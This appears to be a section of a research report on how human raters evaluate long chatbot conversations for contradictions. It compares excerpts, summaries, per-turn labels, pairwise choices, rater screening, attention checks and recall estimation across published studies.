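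The same could happen with contradictions. If a user replies "but you told me to bake it on Friday", the rater learns of the fault without having to remember turn 4. The user in the birthday conversation doesn't notice the contradiction and goes on to discuss the starter, which might persuade a rater with a faint doubt about turn 26 to dismiss it. An evaluator could get both kinds of evidence by asking raters to judge each chatbot turn before they see the user's reply, letting them revise that judgment afterward, and keeping both answers.

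### Conversations too long to read

Evaluators can't ask raters to read all of a very long conversation. In *Beyond a Million Tokens*, Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025) built 100 conversations to test how well language models remember, using language models to write both the user's and the AI assistant's messages. The longest conversations average almost 21,000 messages.

Two annotators with a background in computer science then judged the quality of each conversation from excerpts. They read the first 25 exchanges, 25 from the middle, 25 near the end and some random ones in between, where an exchange is a question with its answer and any follow-ups. They rated coherence 4.53 out of 5 on average. In a trial on 20 conversations, their kappa for coherence was 0.70.

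Excerpts like these preserve most of what a rater needs to judge style and flow, but they often leave out statements needed to spot global contradictions. If a rater reads a share *f* of a conversation and two contradictory statements fall in random places, the chance of reading both is about *f*². The next table applies this estimate to the three blocks of 25 exchanges, leaving out the random extras. Tokens are the pieces of words that language models process.

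| Length in tokens | Average number of exchanges | Share read | Chance of reading both halves of a global contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128,000 | 107 | 70% | 49% |
| 500,000 | 416 | 18% | 3% |
| 1 million | 842 | 9% | 0.8% |
| 10 million | 7,757 | 1% | 0.01% |

When a contradiction is between neighbouring exchanges, a rater's chance of reading both is close to the share of the conversation they read. In the longest conversations, a rater is therefore about a hundred times more likely to read both parts of a local contradiction than of a global one. The coherence scores don't reflect this, averaging 4.4 for the shortest conversations and 4.6 for the longest.

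Annotators gave those scores even though Tavakoli and colleagues had deliberately written contradictory statements into the conversation plans to test whether a model would detect them later. The annotators did not necessarily make mistakes, because their instructions defined coherence as smooth transitions and consistent threads and did not ask them to look for contradictions. But a score of 4.6 does not mean that the conversations were free of contradictions.

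Chen, Lau and Frermann (2026), in *CIG*, gave raters a memory summary instead of excerpts. The conversations were televised debates and community meetings between people. Raters from Prolific, another crowdwork platform, judged how much each contribution added to the discussion, which requires knowing what people have already said. For each contribution, they saw the topic, the three contributions just before it, and a summary of relevant earlier claims written by GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.51 to 0.67 across the questions and the two settings, after Chen and colleagues removed 10 of their 88 raters for persistently disagreeing with the others.

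This way of building the summary would make contradictions harder to find. A language model first splits each contribution into single claims and removes hedges, so "I feel that maybe the transport cost is too high" becomes "the transport cost is too high". It then compares each new claim with the same speaker's earlier ones and replaces any that the new claim contradicts. Suppose an evaluator kept such a record of the birthday conversation. A rater judging turn 26 might still see the advice to bake the tart on Friday. After that turn, the record would contain only Saturday, and anyone judging the conversation from the final record would conclude that the chatbot had said Saturday all along. Removing hedges would also hide a change from "usually safe" to "safe".

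Chen and colleagues checked whether a summary could replace the full transcript and found that ratings based on the two were highly correlated. However, they used a language model to rate information gain, and did not test whether people find as many faults with a summary as with the full text.

For contradictions, it would probably be better to show only the turns on one subject, in their original wording. Searching the birthday conversation for "tart" would put turns 3, 4 and 26 on one screen, where the conflict between Friday and Saturday would be hard to miss. The search would fail when the two turns use different words for the same thing, and the evaluator would have to choose the subjects. But this method wouldn't rely on a model to select the important details.

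### A score, a choice or a label for every turn

The question that raters have to answer also affects what they report. The largest comparison of question types for this purpose is the ABC-Eval study by Finch, Finch and Choi (2022), in *Don't Forget Your ABC's*. Students held 400 conversations with four chatbots, averaging 30 turns. Workers from a data-labelling company, Surge, then rated each conversation in four ways:

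- a Likert rating of the whole conversation for eight qualities, such as consistency and relevance;
- a Likert rating of every chatbot turn for the same eight qualities;
- a choice between two conversations for each of the eight;
- the 16 behaviour labels for every chatbot turn.

Finch and colleagues divided the behaviour labels into eight tasks of one to four labels each. One task covered self-contradiction, partner contradiction and needless repetition. For each task, raters trained on three conversations written to contain clear and borderline cases, and had to do well on the third. So few Mechanical Turk workers passed that the main study did not use them.

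A second rater repeated the work on 100 of the conversations, and raters agreed more on most behaviour labels than on most scores or choices. Finch and colleagues also tested how well each question distinguished the four chatbots. The table shows how many of the six possible pairs of chatbots differed reliably (at the 5% level) on the questions closest to contradiction. These results use 32 conversations per chatbot, or 32 comparisons per pair for the choices.

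| Question | Pairs of chatbots separated, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Self-contradiction label | 5 |
| Needless repetition label | 3 |
| Partner contradiction label | 1 |
| Consistency score for each turn | 2 |
| Consistency score for the whole conversation | 2 |
| Choice of the more consistent conversation | 1 |

The label for self-contradiction did much better than any question about "consistency", perhaps partly because consistency combines faults on which the chatbots differed in opposite directions. The result for partner contradictions doesn't necessarily mean that the label is weak, since the four chatbots may have contradicted their partners about equally often, as Finch and colleagues point out.

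The figures for labels probably make them look somewhat better than they are. Thirty-two conversations provide about 480 chatbot turns to label but only 32 overall scores. A chatbot that contradicts itself once may be more likely to do so again in the same conversation, so the 480 turns carry less independent information than a simple test of proportions assumes.

Finch and colleagues then compared the answers with the overall quality scores that the students who talked to the chatbots had given their own conversations. The behaviour labels predicted these scores better than the other question types did, and the three labels for contradiction and repetition were among the faults with a substantial link to quality. This is evidence that the raters were flagging something real, because careless flags would not predict what a different person thought of the conversation. It is only weak evidence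 about recall, because the labels of a rater who finds only the most annoying contradictions could still predict quality quite well.

Finch and colleagues think a single score per conversation may still be the most cost-effective way to measure overall quality alone. They recommend adding behaviour labels when an evaluator wants to know what is wrong with a chatbot.

### What the questions cost

Labelling every turn takes much longer than giving a few overall scores. The figures below are median times for a 30-turn conversation and estimated costs for all 400 conversations at $20 an hour. The final set contains the labels that Finch and colleagues kept after their analysis.

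| Method | Median minutes | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Final set of behaviour labels | 15.2 | $2,023 |
| All 16 behaviour labels | 25.6 | $3,414 |
| Likert rating of each turn, eight qualities | 19.9 | $2,658 |
| Likert rating of the conversation, eight qualities | 2.8 | $374 |
| Pairwise choice, eight qualities | 4.4 | $290 |

A pairwise choice takes longer than a Likert rating, but it covers two conversations, so its total time is the lowest. The two methods that label or score every turn take a lot of time partly because they use many small tasks, and a person has to read the conversation again from the beginning for each new task.

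An evaluator who cares only about contradictions and repetition needs just one of those tasks. Finch and colleagues paid $0.87 per conversation for it, or about $350 for all 400, which is close to the cost of overall scores. At their target wage, $0.87 pays for about 2.6 minutes. In that time a rater has to read 30 turns and decide on three labels for each of 15 chatbot turns, which leaves little time to scroll back and check a suspicion. They based the rates on completion times in a pilot, so raters seem to have worked this fast. An evaluator who wants raters to compare distant turns may need to pay for more time than they would naturally take, and tell them what the extra time is for.

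Mehri and colleagues note that rating each additional quality makes an evaluation slower and more expensive, so teams tend to drop some. If the purpose of the evaluation is to find contradictions, it is sensible to drop general qualities such as informativeness. In the ABC-Eval data, questions about how much a chatbot knew were poor predictors of quality.

### How many questions at once

Finch and colleagues arrived at small tasks through a series of pilots with students. In the first pilot, each rater had three tasks with four to nine labels apiece. Agreement was very low, and the raters complained that tracking so many labels put an unreasonable cognitive load on them. In the second pilot, each task had only one to four related labels, and Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.18 to 0.49.

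| | Labels per task | Alpha, all raters | Alpha, graduate-level raters only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot | 4–9 | 0.18 (11 people, 4 conversations) | 0.39 (4 people, 2 conversations) |
| Second pilot | 1–4 | 0.49 (5 people, 6 conversations) | 0.50 (4 people, 6 conversations) |

Most of that improvement probably came from a change of raters. The first group was a fairly even mix of undergraduates and people with graduate-level education, but four of the five raters in the second group had graduate-level education. Among graduate-level raters alone, alpha rose by 0.11, compared with 0.31 for all raters.

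The remaining 0.11 and the raters' complaints are both consistent with an effect of load, but several other things changed between the pilots. The conversations were different, and Finch and colleagues had revised the instructions and examples after seeing the first results. Raters in the second pilot also labelled each conversation for only some of the faults, so they had less work overall as well as fewer labels per task. With four raters and a handful of conversations, chance could also account for a good part of the difference. Finch and colleagues warn that the pilots are not directly comparable.

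Even if smaller tasks did raise agreement, they may not have raised recall. Two raters can agree more often because they both stop guessing, and the pilot could not measure recall because nobody knew how many faults its conversations contained. Testing this would require an experiment that plants contradictions in conversations and compares short and long lists of labels.

Small tasks are probably still the better choice, since the evidence favours them and their main drawback is extra reading. They could backfire if the faults are very rare. In the ABC-Eval conversations, self-contradictions, partner contradictions and repetitions each appeared in roughly 5% of chatbot turns, so raters had something to flag in most conversations. With a better chatbot, a rater looking only for contradictions might go an hour without finding one, which makes them more likely to lose focus and to need stronger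 evidence before flagging one. Keeping repetition in the same task, as Finch and colleagues did, gives the rater a little more to do without adding an unrelated kind of judgment.

### Which chatbots each question can separate

No question type is best for every comparison. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) compared BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, with three variants. One could give shorter replies, one was 30 times smaller, and one lacked the final training on dialogues and often made less sense in context. All four are now obsolete, but evaluators still encounter these kinds of differences between chatbots.

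Crowdworkers judged the chatbots in several ways. In one method, a worker chatted with the system and chose between replies from two chatbots at every turn. In another, a worker read two finished conversations and chose the better chatbot. In the others, a worker chatted with a single chatbot, answered a yes-or-no question about each reply and gave a final score from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the full BlenderBot beat each variant on the question of which chatbot people would prefer for a long conversation, or on the nearest equivalent. A result of 50% means that the method showed no difference between the two.

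| Variant | Choice at every turn | Choice between whole conversations | Yes or no for every reply | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| 30 times smaller | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| No dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

People who saw both chatbots side by side noticed the difference in length, while those who saw one at a time mostly did not. For the smaller model, all the methods gave results so close to 50% that their order may be due to chance. The methods differed most in the last row, where choosing at every turn showed the weakness of the variant without dialogue training far more clearly than any other method did. The 93% is somewhat inflated because Smith and colleagues left out the first reply and counted only which chatbot won more turns in each conversation. Counting each remaining reply separately gives 82%, still the highest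 figure in the row.

Smith and colleagues suggest that a nonsensical reply is obvious to someone taking part in a conversation but less so to someone reading it afterwards. If so, outside readers miss faults that a participant would catch. But people who answered yes or no for every reply during their own conversations distinguished the two chatbots no better than outside readers did. Seeing a sensible alternative next to the bad reply probably matters more than taking part.

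Having workers choose a reply at every turn is a poor way to study contradictions. The chosen reply becomes part of the conversation, and both chatbots continue from it. After a few turns the history contains replies from both, so a chatbot may contradict a claim that the other one made. Evaluators also cannot use this method on existing conversations, because two chatbots whose conversations have already diverged no longer share a history to reply to.

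A different weakness of final scores is that they may give too much weight to late turns. Smith and colleagues found that workers' ratings of late replies predicted their final scores better than their ratings of early replies did. They interpret this as a possible recency bias, in which people remember the latest turns best when they sum up. Alternatively, the first replies may have been mostly greetings, which gave workers little to judge. If the bias is real, a contradiction at turn 14 will lower a chatbot's score less than the same contradiction at turn 26, and two chatbots with the same number of faults could get different scores because of where the faults occurred.

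Scores for a single chatbot also depended heavily on the day Smith and colleagues collected them, perhaps because different workers were available, so they ran all four chatbots at the same time. A difference between this month's average and last month's may reflect a change in the raters.

Each speaker sent only six messages in these conversations, which left little room for global contradictions. The study helps show which questions reveal senseless or short replies, but the ABC-Eval results are a better guide to contradictions across 20 or more turns, although they come from trained raters.

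### The choices side by side

The times in the table below are median minutes from ABC-Eval for 30-turn conversations, unless the row gives another source. The entries about what a choice hides combine measured results with the reasoning above, because none of these studies counted how many planted contradictions raters missed under each design.

| Choice | What it can hide | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
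| Show the whole conversation | Nothing is out of view, but raters may still miss global contradictions | Reading time grows with length |
| Show a few preceding turns | Every clash with a turn outside the window; responses also tend to look better than they are | Little reading |
| Show the user's first request | Almost all self-contradictions, and clashes with anything the user said later | Very little reading; suits users whose wishes don't change |
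| Show a summary | Clashes that turn on a dropped detail, a lost hedge or a claim that a newer one has replaced | Little reading, but somebody has to check the summary |
| Show excerpts | Nearly all global contradictions in a very long conversation | Reading time stays fixed however long the conversation is |
| Show the user's next message | Faults that the user accepted, if raters follow the user's lead | One more message to read |
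| Ask for one score per conversation | Which fault occurred and where; early faults may count for less | 2.8 minutes for eight qualities |
| Ask for a choice between two conversations | Faults that both chatbots share | 4.4 minutes per pair for eight qualities |
| Ask for a choice between replies at every turn | Self-contradictions, because the history mixes two chatbots | About 5.7 hours of work per pair of chatbots and question, in the study by Smith and colleagues |
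| Ask for a score for every turn | Which fault lowered the score | 19.9 minutes for eight qualities |
| Ask for a few behaviour labels per task | Any fault that has no label | 15.2 minutes for the final set; about 2.6 for contradictions and repetition alone, judging by the pay |
| Ask for many behaviour labels in one task | Probably some faults that raters lose track of | Less rereading, but lower agreement in the pilots |

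## Choosing, training and screening raters

Two raters can answer the same question about the same conversation and find very different numbers of faults. Evaluators try to recruit better raters with platform filters, entrance tests and attention checks. These methods remove careless raters, but most don't test whether a person notices contradictions.

### How far apart groups of raters can be

The clearest comparison of rater groups used summaries of short stories, not dialogues. *STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) used 32 amateur stories from Reddit, averaging 767 words, and three summaries of each, averaging 139 words, written by language models of the time. Raters judged whether a summary misrepresented the story or added unsupported details. Like raters looking for contradictions in a conversation, they had to compare a statement with something they had read earlier. But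 they knew to check every sentence against the story, whereas someone rating a conversation has to work out which earlier turn matters, if any does.

Subbiah and colleagues first had four workers from Mechanical Turk and four from Upwork, a site for hiring freelancers, give each summary a single yes-or-no label for faithfulness. A summary counted as faithful if at least three of a site's four workers approved it. By this rule, the Mechanical Turk workers found 97% of the summaries faithful and the Upwork workers 64%. The authors found 45% faithful. These figures seem to cover only 33 of the 96 summaries, because the paper repeats the 64% and 45% for that subset and says the authors found 55% of all 96 faithful. The counts below follow from the paper's percentages for the 33 summaries. The last row combines the errors that several methods found.

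| Raters | Summaries flagged as faulty, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk workers, one label per summary | 1 |
| Upwork workers, one label per summary | 12 |
| Upwork workers, one label per sentence | 15 |
| The authors | 18 |
| All accepted errors combined | 25 |

The Mechanical Turk workers found at most one of the 25 faulty summaries. They may have skimmed, or noticed problems and not reported them. Either way, an evaluator who relied on them would have concluded that the models rarely made mistakes.

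Three Upwork workers labelled every sentence in all 96 summaries and explained each flag. A summary counted as faulty if at least two of them flagged the same sentence, and 35 summaries met this test. The workers' kappa was 0.85, which would normally be enough to accept their labels. Subbiah and colleagues called 14 of the faulty summaries "easy", because all three workers had flagged the sentence, and the other 21 "hard".

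They then tried two other methods. In the first, the three authors labelled each summary as a whole and discussed their disagreements until they agreed, which took about ten hours. Before the discussion, all three had given the same label to only 46% of the summaries, compared with about 26% expected by chance. In the second, three new Upwork workers labelled each summary after reading GPT-4's list of possible errors. The authors then threw out the false errors and merged the results of all three methods, which left 60 faulty summaries.

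| Method | "Easy" summaries found, out of 14 | "Hard" summaries found, out of 21 | Faulty summaries found, out of 60 | Sound summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label for each sentence | 14 | 21 | 35 (58%) | 0, by definition |
| Authors | 13 (93%) | 11 (52%) | 43 (72%) | 0, by definition |
| GPT-4's suggestions | 13 (93%) | 16 (76%) | 50 (83%) | 15 |

Subbiah and colleagues say the sentence-level workers found about two thirds of the errors, slightly more than the 58% of faulty summaries in the table. All these recall figures are probably too high, because the merged set can't include faults that every method missed. The last column shows zeros for the first two methods only because the researchers accepted all their flags. But they checked the flags from the group that saw GPT-4's suggestions, and 15 of the 65 summaries this group had marked as faulty turned out to be sound, partly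 because a plausible suggestion can persuade people.

Twelve of the 60 faulty summaries were caught by only one method, and each method caught some that the others missed. Only the group with GPT-4's suggestions caught a summary in which the same man rejects and insults the main character. In the story, one man rejects her and his husband insults her. The mistake is obvious once somebody points it out. The workers who labelled each sentence agreed so well partly because they overlooked the same things.

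### Experts, crowdworkers and students

In *STORYSUMM*, the researchers did better than the workers they hired, but they also knew they were looking for missed errors and spent a long time on it. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *SNAC*, suggest that expertise adds less. They studied machine-written summaries of books and film scripts, typically 35 to 40 sentences long, and labelled ten of the book summaries themselves. They then invited Mechanical Turk workers with experience of language research to label two of the ten for $12, and sent each worker individual feedback. The 11 workers they recruited labelled 150 summaries, with three workers on each.

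Krippendorff's alpha for whether a sentence had any coherence error was 0.77 among the experts and 0.59 among the workers. But both groups had trouble agreeing on inconsistencies, the category closest to contradictions. A second expert marked only 20% of the text that at least one expert had marked as inconsistent, and the figure for workers was 14%. Ignoring small differences in where the marked text began and ended raised these to 37% and 23%.

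Goyal and colleagues also compared one worker's flags with the combined flags of the other two. The single worker found 71% of the characters who appeared without an introduction, 36% of the abrupt changes of scene and 17% of the references to things the summary had never mentioned. These are not true recall figures, because the standard is other workers' opinions. Even so, the same people with the same training were about four times as good at finding unintroduced characters as at finding references to things never mentioned. An entrance test that averages over several kinds of fault could admit raters who are excellent at spotting new characters but poor at spotting contradictions.

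*Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2024) compared four groups of raters on the ABC-Eval chatbot conversations: the 46 students who had talked to the chatbots, eight other students, 32 workers from the data-labelling company Surge, and three developers of a different chatbot. Each group gave Likert ratings and pairwise choices, but no behaviour labels. When two groups rated the consistency of the same conversations, their agreement (alpha) ranged from 0.20 to 0.51.

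The next table gives each group's average gap between two chatbots' Likert ratings for consistency, in standard deviations.

| Group | Average gap in consistency |
|---|---|
| Surge workers | 0.39 |
| Students who only read the conversations | 0.32 |
| Chatbot developers | 0.31 |
| Students who had talked to the chatbots | 0.13 |

The developers saw larger gaps than any other group on seven of the eight qualities, from grammar to engagingness, but not on consistency. Knowing how chatbots work may not help much in remembering what one of them said 20 turns ago. The students who had held the conversations saw the smallest gap in consistency, and Finch and colleagues suggest that outside readers judge it better because they aren't swayed by having taken part in the chat. But a larger gap isn't necessarily more accurate, and three developers who rated fewer than half of the conversations can't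 represent their profession.

Differences between chatbots varied less across groups of raters in the Likert ratings than in the pairwise choices. Changing groups partway through a project is therefore riskier with pairwise choices. The 2024 study also advises against using developers to learn what ordinary people think of a chatbot. That advice matters less when the aim is to find contradictions, because a contradiction exists whether or not a typical user would mind it.

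### Training with feedback

ABC-Eval shows how to train raters for a particular fault. For each behaviour label, Finch and colleagues listed the cases that should and shouldn't count, concentrating on turns that their pilot raters had got wrong. They then rewrote the three training conversations heavily, often by inserting turns, until every case on the list appeared.

After each conversation, the software shows every turn on which the rater's labels differ from the correct ones and explains why. A rater qualifies for most tasks, including the one on contradictions and repetition, with mistakes on at most two turns of the third conversation. The limit is one turn for the two simplest tasks, which cover antisocial and incomprehensible replies.

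There is little evidence on how much training and screening raters helps. In a pilot with four undergraduates, performance generally improved from one training conversation to the next, and the students said the training helped them understand the tasks. Alpha was 0.43 for everyone and 0.45 for those who passed, a difference too small to be meaningful.

Because the limit on mistakes treats misses and false alarms alike, it can let through raters who miss faults. A rater who never flags anything makes one mistake per faulty turn, and so would pass a test with only two faulty turns. The test conversation needs more faulty turns than the number of mistakes allowed, and a separate limit on misses would be better still.

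A screening test needs enough contradictions to distinguish good raters from lucky ones. Suppose one candidate catches 80% of contradictions and another catches 40%. If the test has three contradictions and candidates must find two to pass, the better candidate will pass 90% of the time and the weaker one 35% of the time. With ten contradictions and seven required, the chances are 88% and 5%. Several of the ten should be far from the turns they contradict, so that the test measures the skill the evaluator cares about.

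Before the main study, Finch and colleagues offered five conversations to three groups for two weeks. Only the Surge workers finished all eight tasks, because too few students took part and too few Mechanical Turk workers qualified. But the Surge workers earned about twice as much per hour as the others, and a Surge employee had picked the 125 eligible workers for their good record on earlier projects. Pay and this earlier selection probably explain some of the apparent difference between platforms.

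### How few pass a strict test

Mechanical Turk keeps records of workers' past tasks, and evaluators often use them to screen raters. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) admitted only American workers with more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. They then tested 200 of these workers on judging document summaries.

| Stage | Workers remaining |
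|---|---|
| Passed the platform filter and started | 200 |
| Passed an attention check | 138 |
| Also made at most one mistake in judging three summaries on six qualities | 26 |
| Also finished ten further tasks, about an hour's work | 12 |

A nearly perfect approval rate is evidently a poor predictor of whether a worker can do this kind of task. The entrance test paid $1, or about $2 an hour, so higher pay might have produced more careful answers. The last stage measured persistence more than skill, because it removed people who declined the work or stopped partway. One of the 12 who finished submitted most tasks in less time than it takes to read the document.

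The whole procedure cost $514, or about $43 for each worker who passed. At that rate, finding a team of 20 would cost about $860 and require more than 300 candidates. The selected workers agreed with one another more than the 276 workers who had passed only the platform filter. On a new task, comparing the information in pairs of summaries, alpha was 0.53 for the selected workers and 0.08 for the others.

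It is unclear whether the selection procedure made the ratings more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues compared the selected workers with experts on 50 of the ratings, the correlation was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.65, which is compatible with anything from strong disagreement to good agreement. The procedure had chosen people who understood the instructions in the same way and were willing to keep going. An evaluator who wants raters to catch contradictions would also need to know whether those people remember turn 4 when they reach turn 26.

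### What attention checks catch

An attention check is an item that anyone who is reading should get right. Raters who fail it are probably clicking at random. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, excluding these raters raised average alpha on the entrance test from 0.25 to 0.41.

Pass rates on attention checks vary widely, partly because the term covers very different tests. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) asked Prolific workers to mark errors in one-line advertisements that a language model had written from hotel descriptions. One check was an advertisement that praised a Dubai hotel's view over the Hudson River. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) asked Prolific workers to rate dialogues in which one person recommended films to another.

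| Study | What raters had to do | Share who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | Give two answers that the form dictated, rate a nonsensical dialogue low and take a plausible amount of time | 94% of 124 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Follow a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and pick certain answers | 69% of 200 |
| Schmidtová and colleagues | Deal correctly with two advertisements chosen as checks | 24% of 124 |

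The hotel checks came closest to the real task, because the rater had to compare two texts, and they had by far the lowest pass rate. The rate was low despite three pilot studies, a requirement that workers be native speakers with good approval rates, and a bonus that raised the pay of those who passed from £8 to £12.60 an hour. If an evaluator reports that 94% of raters passed the attention checks, the checks may simply have been easier.

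Even a realistic check is little use for predicting whether raters will catch subtle faults if its planted error is obvious. Subbiah and colleagues hired sentence-level workers only if they got every answer right on a short exercise. The exercise paired a story narrated by a dead man with a four-sentence summary that mentioned a promotion that wasn't in the story. The workers who passed later missed 25 of the 60 faulty summaries. In the birthday conversation, a comparable check would be a turn advising the user to serve the guests gravel. Any rater paying attention would flag that, but most could still miss that the tart has moved from Friday to Saturday.

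Such checks may also become less useful as models improve. In *STORYSUMM*, 40% of the faulty summaries from older models were "hard", compared with 75% of those from newer ones. All of these models are now out of date, and the newer ones were summarising longer stories, but the trend suggests that obvious planted errors are becoming less like real ones.

The hotel study also found that a long text can make raters flag errors that aren't there. When specialists at the hotel company reviewed 60 of the errors that workers had marked, 32 were not errors. These false flags were more common with longer descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in the description assumed it was invented, although the instructions encouraged them to use the browser's search function.

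This is consistent with the idea that long conversations lead to missed contradictions. The hotel workers were looking for unsupported claims, so they flagged a claim when they couldn't find support for it. A rater looking for contradictions accepts turn 26 when they can't find an earlier turn that clashes with it. For an evaluator who uses both labels, the same difficulty in searching can therefore cause false alarms for unsupported claims and misses for contradictions.

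### Raters who hand the task to a chatbot

Attention checks rely on the assumption that whoever passes them is a person. That assumption was already doubtful in 2023, when *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* estimated that 33–46% of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model for a summarising task. More recent estimates vary widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded keystrokes, pasted text and switches between browser tabs. They suspected chatbot use in under 10% of Prolific participants and over 80% of Mechanical Turk participants, but could not confirm individual cases.

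*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* reports a similar rate for Prolific, where about 9% of 928 participants between May and July 2025 submitted answers that their own keystrokes could not have produced. Occasional chatbot use is more common. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used a chatbot for at least some of their survey work.

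All of these studies involved surveys or written answers. Raters who label behaviours only click, so they have no prose for a chatbot to write, but they can still paste a 30-turn transcript into one and ask for the contradictions, which takes less effort than reading it. The number of raters who do this is unknown, but evaluators of AI systems rely on the same workers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers through crowdwork. Their most common purpose was judging the output of models, and 44 had seen answers that they believed a chatbot had written.

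Screening can make the problem worse, because a harder entrance test will favour candidates who use a chatbot unless the evaluator also monitors how they produce their answers. In the keystroke study, participants caught cheating outperformed the honest ones by up to 1.5 standard deviations. Two language models also passed the hotel check that three quarters of the workers failed.

Labels that raters get from a language model may be no worse than a tired person's, but the evaluator could have bought them directly from the model for much less and would have known their source. If several raters consult the same model, they will also miss the same contradictions, and their high agreement will look like evidence that the labels are correct.

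Xu and Malkin tested two ways to stop crowd workers from using AI. When they asked Prolific participants not to use it, they found no sign that anyone did. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced chatbot use but made the data worse. For rating tasks, an evaluator could ask for a short typed reason with each flag and record pasting, scrolling and time spent on the transcript. The evaluator could then question a rater who flagged turn 26 as inconsistent with turn 4 but never scrolled past turn 10.

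### Strictness and detection

Raters who read equally carefully can still differ in how harshly they judge. The Center for Employment Opportunities, an American employment charity, trained 12 job coaches to pass or fail an AI coach on several qualities and gave them 54 transcripts. The definitions, on which the coaches had taken quizzes, explained what to look for but not how good the coaching had to be to pass. On several qualities the coaches agreed less than chance would predict, because some passed only excellent coaching while others failed only the worst.

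Müller and colleagues tried to separate such differences from differences between conversations. Their 117 accepted raters judged 200 film dialogues on 18 qualities, with about five raters for each dialogue. They modelled each rating as

*y*ᵢⱼ = *μ* + *d*ᵢ + *r*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *μ* is the overall average, *d*ᵢ is how much better or worse dialogue *i* is, *r*ⱼ is how generous rater *j* is, and *e*ᵢⱼ is everything else. The reliability of an average over *k* raters is then

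reliability = *σ*²(*d*) / (*σ*²(*d*) + [*σ*²(*r*) + *σ*²(*e*)] / *k*)

where each *σ*² is the variance of that term. A value of 1 means that the scores reflect only the dialogues, and 0 means that they reflect only the raters and noise.

When the model left out rater strictness (*r*ⱼ), the reliability of a single rating was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. With strictness included, reliability ranged from 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction. Averaging about five raters raised the range to 0.41–0.69. Müller and colleagues conclude that differences in strictness had hidden a real signal.

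The contrast is probably exaggerated. The formula above still counts differences between raters as noise, so the two models should give roughly the same results when raters get their dialogues at random. Krippendorff's alpha also doesn't adjust for raters' strictness, and it ranged from 0.14 to 0.28, close to the full model's figures. The zeros may come partly from a problem in fitting the simpler model. A safer conclusion is that one person's rating gives little information about a dialogue, and the average of five gives considerably more.

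The ratings also showed a halo effect. Raters who liked a dialogue tended to score it well on nearly everything, so scores for accuracy, ease of use, trust and satisfaction largely rose and fell together. If the same is true of consistency ratings, a low score may come from a rater who disliked the conversation but never noticed a contradiction.

Behaviour labels make it easier to tell a rater's strictness from their ability to detect faults, provided that the evaluator knows where the faults are. If two raters label 1,000 turns, of which 50 are known to contain a contradiction, the evaluator can compare how many of those 50 each rater catches and how many of the other 950 each flags by mistake.

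| | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions flagged, out of 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Sound turns flagged, out of 950 | 95 | 5 |
| All flags | 120 | 30 |
| Recall | 50% | 50% |
| Precision | 21% | 83% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.3 | 2.6 |

Rater A looks four times as strict as Rater B but finds no more contradictions. An evaluator could adjust for strictness by scaling A's flags down or B's up. This could make their totals match, but it would not recover the contradictions either rater missed.

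The two problems also call for different training. Raters who disagree about what counts as a contradiction need feedback on borderline cases, such as whether changing "usually safe" to "safe" qualifies. Raters who miss a contradiction between turn 4 and turn 26 would recognize it at once if shown both turns, so more examples of contradictions will help them little. They need practice in searching back through the transcript, and time to do it.

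## Measuring what raters miss and combining their answers

In the comparison of Rater A and Rater B, the evaluator knew which 50 turns contained a contradiction. Evaluators of real conversations don't know this, so they have to estimate recall indirectly. The cheapest way is to have two people label the same conversations and measure how much their flags overlap.

### How far two raters overlap

The ABC-Eval conversations provide data of this kind. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (Finch, Paek and Choi, 2023) compared two rounds of labels on 1,634 chatbot turns from 108 of the conversations. The two raters for each conversation came from the pool of trained Surge workers, so the results describe an average rater rather than two particular people.

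To measure the overlap, Finch and colleagues used F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with one round standing in for the truth. If the raters flag *A* and *B* turns and have *S* flags in common, then

F1 = 2*S* / (*A* + *B*)

| Label | Turns flagged | Turns on which the rounds agree | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | 101 | 93.1% | 0.44 |
| Partner contradiction | 151 | 90.5% | 0.49 |
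| Repetition | 129 | 93.5% | 0.59 |

Agreement exceeds 90% mainly because raters didn't flag most turns. F1 doesn't count those turns, and it was lower for self-contradictions than for any of the other eight labels in the comparison.

Finch and colleagues don't say whether the 101 counts the turns that one rater flagged or those that either did, but their other figures show that it is the average for one round. The rounds disagreed on 6.9% of 1,634 turns, or about 113. With an F1 of 0.443, they had about 45 flags in common and 202 in total, or 101 per round. The same calculation reproduces the printed count for all nine labels.

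### From overlap to recall

Under three assumptions, F1 is the same as recall. Suppose that the conversations contain *N* contradictions, that each rater finds a share *r* of them, that one rater's misses are independent of the other's, and that nobody raises a false alarm. Each rater then flags *rN* turns and they have *r*²*N* in common, so

F1 = 2*r*²*N* / (*rN* + *rN*) = *r*

An F1 of 0.44 would therefore mean that a trained rater finds 44% of self-contradictions. If the two raters' recalls differ, F1 is their harmonic mean, which is slightly below the ordinary average.

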